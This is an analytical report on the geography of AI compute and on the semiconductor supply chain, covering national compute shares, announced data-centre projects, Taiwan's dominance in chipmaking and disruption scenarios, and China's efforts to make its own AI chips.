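
By the customs-based estimate, the United States has between four and five times as much AI compute as China per dollar of output at market exchange rates. All the other economies together produce about 57% of the world's output and received the remaining 18% of the compute. Their ratio of compute share to output share is 0.3, about half of China's.

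## Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, out of the 18% that did not go to the United States or China. *Tomorrow's market today* (2026), from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by the Brussels economics institute Bruegel that the EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity this year and the United States around 78%. The Associated Press article *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gives 5% for Europe and 75% for the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, also assumes 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. These estimates may well rest on the same few datasets, and Europe 2031 counts Norway and the United Kingdom as well as the EU. If the 5% figure is right, Europe had about 1 million H100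 equivalents at the end of 2025, a fifth of what Google owned.

If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 3.3-fold in a year while Europe's share fell from 6.5% to 5%, Europe's own stock still grew about 2.5-fold. Trade data suggest much slower growth. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the consultancy Oxford Economics found that EU imports of AI-related hardware had been flat for a few years, while American imports had risen sharply since 2024. The EU still imports much of its data-centre hardware, so the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The import category may include too much ordinary equipment, or the lists of European sites may include machines that are not yet running.

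### What is running and what is only announced

Companies own nearly all of Europe's AI compute. JUPITER, the EU's flagship public supercomputer, opened in Jülich, Germany, in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. It provides about 2% of Europe's AI compute. The British government's main AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s.

Europe 2031 tracks AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more and expects their capacity to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If companies build most of what they have announced, the total will be almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, so about nine tenths of that capacity does not exist yet. The Nordic countries have most of the present capacity, but France would have 37% of the 2031 total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. AI World counts 101 known AI projects in Europe, and the ten largest make up more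 than half of the planned capacity. Two of those ten are in France. One is a SoftBank data centre, and the other is a campus that the French developer Mistral announced in 2025 with Nvidia, the French state investment bank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. The European total therefore depends heavily on whether a few French sites go ahead.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed to help finance up to five AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the most advanced chips. At 2.4 H100e per chip, five would supply 1.2 million H100e, more than Europe's total stock at the end of 2025. Chip suppliers worldwide delivered about ten times that amount in the first half of 2026.

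Japan's best-documented machine is ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, or about 6,100 H100e. A government research institute opened it to users in January 2025. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* against treating documented machines as national totals, because public sources rarely list all private clusters. Companies and cloud providers presumably have most of Japan's compute.

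South Korea has larger plans. In October 2025, Nvidia said that the Korean government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would deploy more than 260,000 of its chips. The chips would supply around 600,000 H100e, or 3% of the world's stock at the time, while South Korea produces 1.6% of the world's output. But the buyers will install them over several years, during which the world's stock will multiply.

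In India, the conglomerate Reliance reportedly plans a 3-gigawatt site at Jamnagar, and Google announced a gigawatt-scale campus at Visakhapatnam in October 2025. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced investments in India totalling more than $67.5 billion, according to ABP Live. India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in 2025, and most of them probably have few AI chips.

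The largest single plan is in Abu Dhabi, where G42, a local technology group, is to build a 5-gigawatt campus. OpenAI announced the first gigawatt in May 2025. It said it would operate the site with Oracle, using Nvidia chips, and expected the first 200 megawatts to start in 2026. The main chip buyer in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and has supply agreements with Nvidia and AMD.

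The table uses Europe 2031's list of announced gigawatt-scale sites. The last column divides the total by GDP in 2025.

| Economy | Announced sites (gigawatts) | Total | Gigawatts per $1 trillion of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Europe | all known sites by 2031 | 21 | 0.7 |

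Under current plans, the Emirates would have twelve times as much AI capacity as Europe relative to the size of its economy. US chip approvals are a more realistic guide. In November 2025, the US government authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, about as much as in Nvidia's earlier GB200 system, 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts, a little over 1% of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

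### Parity ratios

The EU accounts for 18% of world output, Japan for 3.7% and India for 3.5%, according to the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 figures. The EU has 5% of the world's compute, so its parity ratio is 0.3, half of China's on the customs-based estimate. ABP Live reports that India has 1.6% of the world's compute, which makes its ratio 0.5. That share is probably counted by location, like the 72% ABP Live reports for the United States.

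India appears ahead of Europe on this measure only because its output is small at market exchange rates. After adjustment for purchasing power, the EU has about 14% of world output and India about 8%, and the ratios become 0.4 for the EU and 0.2 for India. The ratios at market exchange rates are still the better guide to what each economy could afford.

No comparable figure is available for Japan's share of compute. To match its share of world output, Japan would have needed about 730,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has less than 1% of that. The economies outside the United States, China, the EU and India together have about 11% of the world's compute and 35% of its output, a ratio of 0.3. If Japan had the same ratio, it would have about 1% of the world's compute, or some 230,000 H100e.

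A small economy needs few chips for its share of the world's stock to match its share of world output. If G42 had all 35,000 of its approved chips running in the middle of 2026, they would have been about 0.3% of the world's stock. The Emirates produces about 0.5% of world output, so its ratio of chip share to output share would be roughly the same as India's, before counting any other chips in the country.

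### A ranking that included unbuilt sites

Published national rankings can differ greatly from these estimates. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* put the United States first with 39.7 million H100e and the Emirates second with 23.1 million, followed by Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million and South Korea with 5.1 million. China came seventh, behind India. The ten countries listed total 79 million.

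The ranking gives ten countries four to five times as much compute as the whole world had. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a worldwide stock of just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million for the end of 2025.

TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company, ranked countries by adding up 746 clusters from Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, which includes planned clusters. Federal Reserve staff charted the planned clusters separately, with dates up to 2030. The ranking lists 39.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for the United States, about 47 times the 850,000 that Pilz and colleagues counted in American systems operating in March 2025. Even allowing for everything that opened later that year, most of the 39.7 million must be capacity that had not been built.

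The company's own numbers give the error away for the Gulf. The table divides each country's H100e by its number of chips.

| Country | H100e in the ranking | AI chips | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

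No chip on sale in 2025 had close to the computing power of 100 H100s. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the dataset estimates computing power for the planned Gulf campuses but not their number of chips, so the campuses add to the computing total but not to the chip count. If all 188,000 Emirati chips existed and each supplied 2.4 H100e, the country would have about 450,000 H100e, or 2% of its ranked total.

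The French and Indian rows pass this test but are still wrong. The ranking gives France 2 gigawatts in 2025, as much as Europe 2031 projects for the whole continent at the end of 2026. It also gives South Korea 3 gigawatts across 13 clusters, which is the size of a single announced campus.

Counting plans also changes the countries' ranking, because governments and companies differ in how much they announce. Chinese developers publish little about future clusters, so China's total includes few of them and is lower than the totals of countries with far fewer working chips. Chinese companies had bought more than 1 million H100e by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian trade press article, repeated the 79 million as computing power that the ten countries control, and suggested that China's low total might reflect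 older hardware or slow adoption.

### Why rich economies have so little

Europe's share of the world's data-centre electricity use is three times its share of AI compute. ABP Live reports forecasts that European data centres will use 45 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 70%. This implies that they used about 64 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 15% of the world total. Something other than a general shortage of data centres must therefore be keeping AI chips away.

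One reason is that Europe has no hyperscaler. According to ECFR, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have around 70% of the European cloud market. Much of what European customers spend on computing therefore goes to companies that can build data centres anywhere and have put most of their AI chips in the United States.

High electricity prices seem to explain less of Europe's lag in AI computing power than delays in connecting to the grid. The European Council on Foreign Relations calculates that a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025 and would bring in around $8,540 if used to run the newest AI chips, rented out at Amazon's list prices. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore cost the owner about 1% of revenue. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so each year of delay would lose the owner about $7.5 billion in rent, while a year's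 electricity would cost $83 million. Large customers pay well below list price, but even a quarter of that revenue would be reason enough to build wherever a grid connection is available first.

Analysts disagree about whether power or money is the tighter limit in Europe. ECFR thinks Europe has enough electricity but developers struggle to raise the money. Oxford Economics' *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) blames planning and energy capacity, which it expects to push new sites from traditional centres such as Frankfurt and Dublin towards the Nordic countries and southern Europe. Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?* cites research from the insurer Allianz that construction costs in Europe are among the world's highest and have been rising more than twice as fast as in major American markets.

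These views are partly compatible, since a continent can have enough electricity in total but too little where developers want it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, compared the projected 2030 electricity demand of six American companies' data centres with each region's generating capacity. The ratio was close to 0.5 in Ireland and below 0.1 in Japan, and they regard anything above 0.25 as a sign of strain. They located the data centres partly by having a language model read company documents, so the exact values are not very reliable. But if the contrast between the two countries is right, a shortage of generating capacity does not explain why Japan has no data centre on the American scale.

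Outside finance matters more for a small developer than for a hyperscaler, which can pay for much of its construction from its own cash flow. A bank will lend for a data centre only if it can estimate what the site will earn over the life of the loan, and rental prices for chips are hard to predict. European wind farms solved a similar problem by selling their electricity years ahead at agreed prices. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants Europe to create a public price for compute so that data centres can borrow in the same way, before an American benchmark becomes the standard. Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026), using calculations by European Investment Bank staff, argue that the EU also has to integrate its national capital markets faster.

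Even with enough money and electricity, these economies would still depend on American chips, and so on American permission. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. In those five countries, an American cloud company can now expand more easily than a local one. The rule doesn't cover any of the economies in this section, but their governments have almost certainly noticed the precedent.

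### The Gulf and the war with Iran

The Gulf states have the capital and energy that European developers lack, so their plans are very large for their economies. This year's war with Iran threatened both the capital and the energy. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, would probably not derail the worldwide construction of AI data centres but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

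The war also made a data centre's location a risk. CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, describes data centres as strategic infrastructure that becomes a military target in a conflict. A 5-gigawatt campus exposes a great deal of compute to a single attack, and insurers and American tenants will presumably want a higher return for accepting that risk. Europe could be affected too, since an Abu Dhabi fund is a backer of Mistral's campus in France.

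These are expectations about what the war might do, and they do not explain delays that began before it. The American approvals of November 2025 preceded the war and covered only a small part of the planned capacity.

### What national programmes could change

Supporters of national programmes think access to AI will become a matter of power, which makes it unsafe to buy from abroad. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that had a meaningful share of the world's compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see AI infrastructure as part of the global balance of power and believe that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Euronews reported an EU envoy's deadline in *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

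Money is the obvious difficulty. The EU has €20 billion (about $23 billion) for gigafactories, while ECFR cites forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $700 billion this year, or about $23 billion every 12 days. Soumaya Keynes's Straits Times column *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) suggests that spending €800 billion over three years on a European frontier model is unrealistic, and even that would come to only about $305 billion a year. The column adds that Europe profits from the boom in other ways, such as through the success of the Dutch machine maker ASML.

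Cooperation might help Europe make better use of what it has. The Bruegel podcast episode *The battle for the AI stack* explores an "Airbus for AI" that would pool compute, capital and expertise across member states. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* examines distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. Utilities are more willing to commit power to several smaller sites than to one multi-gigawatt site, and developers can apply to several national grids at once. RAND finds that this would ease the power shortage and the political bargaining over where to build, but would not add any chips. García-Herrero and Martens (2026), in *Stack battles*, suggest that Europe could instead specialise in areas such as automotive AI and climate modelling and rely more on open-source models. They leave open whether this would make Europe independent or only less dependent.

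The public machines delivered so far are small. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 together supply about 36,000 H100e, less than 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. India's government instead subsidised the rental of chips that private companies own. By late 2025 the scheme had some 38,000 chips, slightly more than the three machines' combined H100e figure, though the chips are a mix of older and newer models.

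## Where the most advanced chips are made

The same few factories, most of them in Taiwan, made nearly every AI chip in Jülich, Abu Dhabi and Virginia. Chip production now limits how fast the world can add AI computing power, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, because demand has exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts and new capacity takes years to build. The Institute for Progress reports that TSMC and the main memory makers had far more orders for 2026 than they could fill, and that some customers offered to pay twice the regular price. Even a government that can afford 100,000 chips may have to wait behind much larger customers.

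### Four steps and their suppliers

Four steps in making an AI chip depend on very few companies. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the last three in the table as possible limits on supply, and all three have been scarce since 2023.

| Step | Suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Logic dies on the 3 nm and 5 nm processes | TSMC for the vast majority, with Samsung and Intel behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
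| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC for essentially all of it | Taiwan |

The numbers in nanometres are names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means denser transistors. A factory makes transistors by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, and finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines, so it can print in one exposure patterns that the older machines need several exposures to print.

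ASML's machine makes this light by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and after eleven reflections little is left:

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

Because only 2% of the light reaches the wafer, an EUV machine needs a very powerful light source and almost perfect mirrors. ASML developed both over about two decades with specialist suppliers, including the German optics firm Zeiss. A rival would have to match those suppliers' skills as well as build the machine. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told World Journal, a Chinese-language US newspaper, that China still depends on ASML and other foreign firms for the equipment it uses to make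 AI chips.

Owning the machines is not enough. A modern logic wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps, and small failure rates multiply. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the die, then:

share of dies that work = *pⁿ*

If a chip takes a thousand steps to make, a 99.99% success rate at each step gives a yield of about 90%, and a 99.9% rate gives about 37%. Engineers raise the success rate by studying failures in mass production, so the company that processes the most wafers tends to learn fastest. TSMC has another advantage because it does not sell chips of its own design, so customers can give it their designs without helping a competitor. This is less true of Samsung and Intel.

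High-bandwidth memory has a similar problem. A stack consists of eight or more memory dies, each ground very thin and wired to the next through holes in the silicon, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If 99% of layers succeed, 89% of twelve-layer stacks work, but only 54% work if 95% of layers succeed. The Chinese memory maker CXMT can use just a fifth of its output of HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

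Customers hesitate to trust a chip packager without a long record, because a fault in joining working logic dies and memory stacks can ruin them all. Even so, packaging is probably the easiest of the four steps to copy. It does not need EUV machines, and Intel and several specialist packaging companies have comparable methods, though so far with much less volume for AI chips.

### From more than twenty manufacturers to three

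In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore made logic chips on the most advanced process. Most dropped out over successive generations. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to leave the newest processes to foundries. AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries in 2009. IBM transferred its plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7 nm process in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make leading-edge logic chips in volume.

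Most of those that left went on designing or making chips, but they could no longer fill a new plant. A leading-edge plant cost two or three billion dollars in the early 2000s. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* estimates that a single 2 nm production module, which starts about 20,000 wafers a month, now costs $25–35 billion. The owner pays most of that before selling anything, and has to recover it from the wafers:

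plant cost per wafer = cost of the plant ÷ (wafers a year at full capacity × years × share of capacity in use)

If a plant costs $30 billion and can make 240,000 wafers a year, its owner must charge $25,000 a wafer just to recover the cost of the building and equipment in five years. If the plant runs at half capacity, the owner must charge $50,000. A company that loses customers therefore has to raise its prices or accept losses, and either makes it harder to pay for the next plant.

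The biggest foundry has far less trouble with this than the others. The sales and market shares in the table are estimates by the market research firm TrendForce for the second quarter of 2026, as reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The last column shows how long each company would take to sell $30 billion of chips at its second-quarter rate.

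| Foundry | Sales in the quarter | Market share | Time to reach $30 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $40.2 billion | 72.5% | 10 weeks |
| Samsung | $3.3 billion | 5.9% | 2.3 years |
| SMIC | $3.0 billion | 5.4% | 2.5 years |
| UMC | $2.2 billion | 3.9% | 3.4 years |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.8 billion | 3.2% | 4.2 years |

These are shares of all contract chipmaking, including old and simple chips, so they understate TSMC's position at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung are also stronger than their foundry sales suggest, because Intel makes processors for itself that these figures leave out, and Samsung can draw on the profits of its memory business. Samsung's share has fallen, however. It was 12.4% at the beginning of 2023, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

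One plant can also make more AI chips than nearly any country could use. About 60 dies of the size Nvidia uses fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work and each finished chip needs two, as in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 60 dies × 0.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.3 million chips a year

At 2.4 H100e each, that is about 10 million H100e, most of the roughly 12 million that suppliers sold worldwide in 2025. Europe took about 5% of the world's AI compute that year, or about 600,000 H100e. A plant that made AI chips only for Europe would use about 6% of its capacity and would have to charge more than $400,000 a wafer to pay for itself in five years. It could fill the rest with chips for phones, cars and computers, but it would have to win those orders away from TSMC.

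American companies solved the problem by giving up their factories. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, chipmaking in the United States shrank over several decades while "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them, took over more of the business. Nvidia is the most successful of them. A foundry can combine orders from many designers to fill plants that no single designer could fill.

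### One frontier, and who can be shut out of it

The leading chip designers all depend on the same TSMC plants, so buyers with access face something close to the single worldwide frontier that forecasters assume. The state of Japanese or American factories does not affect which chips a cloud company in Osaka or Dallas can order.

The same concentration makes it possible to cut a country off from advanced chips. In 2020, the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment or software. TSMC uses both, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders, even though it makes its chips in Taiwan and Huawei is Chinese. The only other companies at the leading edge were Samsung, which relies on much the same equipment, and Intel, which is American. With more than twenty manufacturers to choose from, Huawei might have found one whose government would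 resist American pressure. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* points out that until recent years nearly all of China's compute came from TSMC in Taiwan, as nearly all of America's still does.

Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled high-bandwidth memory ahead of the controls of December 2024, and estimates from Epoch AI fit those reports. The estimates cover how much of each scarce component went to the four largest American designers of AI chips, and count the rest as a remainder. For high-bandwidth memory, the remainder rose to about 38% of world supply in the last quarter of 2024. The remainder also includes any errors in the estimates, so it does not show how much Chinese companies bought.

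Even without a ban, a country can also get fewer chips because manufacturers supply other buyers first. The Institute for Progress argues that all the leading American AI chips compete with Nvidia's H200 for at least one scarce input, so each H200 for China probably displaces a chip for an American customer. US licensing policy requires a company that wants to sell H200s to China to show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Customers in other countries have no such protection.

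China has some means of retaliation. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, and about 90% of the rare earths needed for chip manufacturing. Miller adds that it also supplies gases that Taiwanese factories use, circuit boards and the optical links inside AI servers. China could raise costs and delay deliveries by withholding these. But given a few years, most of them are easier to replace than an EUV machine or a TSMC production line, though rare earths may be the exception.

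### Wafers outside Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking vary widely. In 2022, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* puts Taiwan's current share of leading-edge chips at more than 90%, while Insurance Journal (2026) gives 62% of the most advanced ones. The lower figure probably uses a wider definition that includes more of Samsung's and Intel's output. For the processes that AI chips use, the better estimate of the share made outside Taiwan is under 10%, though TSMC's Arizona plant has presumably raised that share since 2022.

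TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest attempt to change this. The company has raised its planned investment there from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, with ten fabrication plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The table shows each plant's progress, based mainly on Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and TradingCenter's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

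| Arizona plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (5 nm family) | Volume production since late 2024, now contributing to profits |
| Second | 3 nm | Equipment going in, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 (2 nm family) | Equipment due from September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 (2 nm family) | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
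| Fifth | not announced | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |

By then Taiwan will have moved on to newer chips. TSMC has made 2 nm chips there in volume since the end of 2025 and expects to start making their successor, A14, in 2028. A plant it is considering in Texas would not make 2 nm chips until 2031. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced the company's foreign plants may be.

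This lag matters less for AI than for phones. AI chip designers have mostly used the 3 nm and 5 nm families, so the first Arizona plant can already make logic dies for many of today's AI chips, and the second will add a newer process next year. The main shortfall is in volume. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that the company had 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in progress in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Taiwan has about 70% of these projects, and the foreign ones include plants for older processes.

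Tim Cook of Apple expects the Arizona plant to supply more than 100 million chips for the company's products in 2026, and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, says her company has shipped millions of server processors made there. TradingCenter points out that these figures cannot be added together or converted into a share of capacity, because a wafer holds far more small chips than large ones.

Higher costs elsewhere do not explain why so much production stays in Taiwan, at least for AI chips. According to an estimate relayed on SemiWiki, an industry forum, making chips in the United States often costs over 25% more. But memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, so logic dies make up less than half of its production cost. If the dies cost 25% more, the whole chip would cost less than an eighth more to produce, which Nvidia could easily absorb. The time it takes to build plants and train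 people is a more serious obstacle.

Samsung and Intel would add to American capacity. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer, and that Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. Intel already makes its newest processors in Arizona, but it struggles to attract other companies' designs, which it needs for the same reasons that drove GlobalFoundries out of advanced chipmaking.

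In Japan, TSMC's Kumamoto plant, which opened in 2024, makes chips for cars and cameras on older processes. It helps Japan's carmakers but adds no leading-edge capacity. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government money, aims to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology from IBM. It skipped the intermediate generations on which TSMC's engineers gained their experience, and it still has to find enough customers to fill a plant.

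The Semiconductor Industry Association expects the United States to have almost 30% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nm by 2032, and China 2%, according to Ahram Online's *America's Many Chip Vulnerabilities*. Jacobs gives a much lower figure for the United States, about 10% of world output by 2030, but that covers chips of every kind. The 30% could turn out too high because it includes plants that companies had only planned, or too low because it predates the $100 billion that TSMC added in July.

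### Packaging stays behind

Wafer production is moving out of Taiwan faster than packaging is. According to the Straits Times column, even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging. A logic die for an AI chip might therefore be made in Phoenix, shipped to Taiwan to be joined to Korean memory, and sent back as a finished product. Chmura, an American economics consultancy, reports that 94% of American imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan as of January 2026.

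If Taiwan were cut off, the scarcest component would set the number of chips that everyone else could finish:

share of output possible without Taiwan = the smallest of the shares of wafers, packaging and memory outside Taiwan

With 30% of wafers but only 10% of packaging outside Taiwan, the world could finish only 10% of its usual AI chips if Taiwan's production stopped. Memory is a smaller worry because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea, though a war in the region could disrupt that too. The twelve production sites planned for Arizona include two packaging plants, which may be enough for the wafers made there because packaging takes less space and money than making wafers. Until they open, the American share of wafer production is a poor guide to how many AI chips the United States could make on its own.

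### Which economy a Taiwan shock would hurt most

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate by Daniel Carey that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to losses from disruption to the chip supply. Carey traced chips through input-output tables and modelled both a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling in which economies cut their trade ties.

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose an electronics maker spends 30 cents on chips for every dollar of its output, and a carmaker spends 3 cents on chips and 10 cents on electronics. The carmaker's total use of chips per dollar is:

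0.03 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.06

Half of its dependence is hidden in the electronics it buys. Real supply chains have many such layers, and the general formula adds them all. If **A** is the table of what each industry buys per dollar of output, the total requirements are:

**A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

Here **I** is the identity matrix, and each further power of **A** adds another layer of suppliers. This works only if the table lists chips as a separate industry. The OECD working paper *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* used new data that separate chips from the wider computer and electronics industry.

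An economy's exposure then depends mostly on which industries it has. If industries that rely heavily on chips made up 27% of one economy and 10% of another, and used chips the same way in both, the first economy would be 2.7 times as exposed. China's figure is probably higher mainly because it assembles a large part of the world's phones, computers and other electronics.

Standard input-output models assume that every industry keeps using its inputs in fixed proportions. They therefore overstate the damage where companies have stocks or can switch to another chip, and understate it where a missing one-dollar part stops production of a $30,000 car, as happened to many carmakers in 2021. These errors should affect both countries in roughly the same direction, so the ratio of their losses is probably more reliable than any estimate of the losses. But a ratio of 2.7 could mean losses of 2.7%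 and 1% of output, or of 27% and 10%.

Estimates in Insurance Journal suggest that an actual war over Taiwan would also reduce China's GDP more than America's in the first year, though the gap would be smaller.

| Economy | Fall in GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

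In this scenario, China's loss is 1.7 times America's as a share of output. In dollars, the two losses would be almost equal, at about $2.1 trillion for China and $2.0 trillion for the United States, based on 2025 output. The scenario includes general damage to trade as well as the loss of chips, which may explain why its ratio differs from Epoch AI's. A 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and Chinese output by more.

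None of these figures measures exposure in AI compute, where the order is probably reversed and the United States is more exposed than China. American companies get nearly all their AI chips from Taiwan, while China now makes at least some of its own. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese production less than Taiwanese production, because it is hard to stop factories on the mainland without bombing them. But it also predicts that the United States would end chip sales to China and suppress smuggling in a war, so China could fall further behind if it still relied on foreign chips.

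A halt in Taiwanese chip production would also affect the growth of computing power more than its distribution. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a year without any new chips would leave it at 40% of the size it would otherwise have reached. If a tenth of normal production continued elsewhere, the figure would be 46%. The United States would still have about 72% of the existing stock, and its lead would last as long as those chips remained useful. Countries that had planned to buy their first large clusters that year would fall furthest behind their plans.

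These two kinds of exposure lead to different conclusions about whether the chip industry protects Taiwan. Many Taiwanese believe it forms a "silicon shield", since an attack would ruin China's own chip supply. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that export controls may be weakening the shield, because a China that can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips has less to lose. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that China's economy as a whole still has much to lose. The controls cover only the most advanced chips and certain customers, and Chinese factories depend on many ordinary chips.

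RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* goes further than Lawfare and argues that dependence on Taiwan could give China an advantage. It says the United States has no good options if China takes control of the island, because helping Taiwan resist could cause economic turmoil that American voters would not tolerate for long. A country that loses more output can still prevail if its government can endure the loss for longer, and input-output tables do not measure that endurance. According to the Straits Times column, American intelligence agencies do not think China currently plans to invade in 2027.

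Taiwan's factories could also stop without an invasion. The island has frequent earthquakes and imports nearly all its energy. Chmura warned of looming shortages of energy and helium there this year. Maremonti, in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, lists the Strait of Hormuz among the places where a disruption would affect both European and Taiwanese chip companies.

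## Whether China can make enough of its own AI chips

Export controls keep China from hiring TSMC, buying EUV machines or importing the latest high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it is trying to make AI chips without the companies that supply everyone else. One benchmark for making enough is a share of the world's AI chips equal to China's share of world output, which is 17%. Suppliers sold about 12 million H100e worldwide in 2025 and would sell about 30 million in 2026 if sales grew 2.5-fold, so China would need about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100e in 2026 and that it accounts for about 80% of Chinese production. That implies a national total of about 1.1 million, a little over a fifth of what China would need.

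### Fine patterns without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. To make finer patterns, SMIC exposes the same layer several times through different masks, and each exposure fills gaps left by the others.

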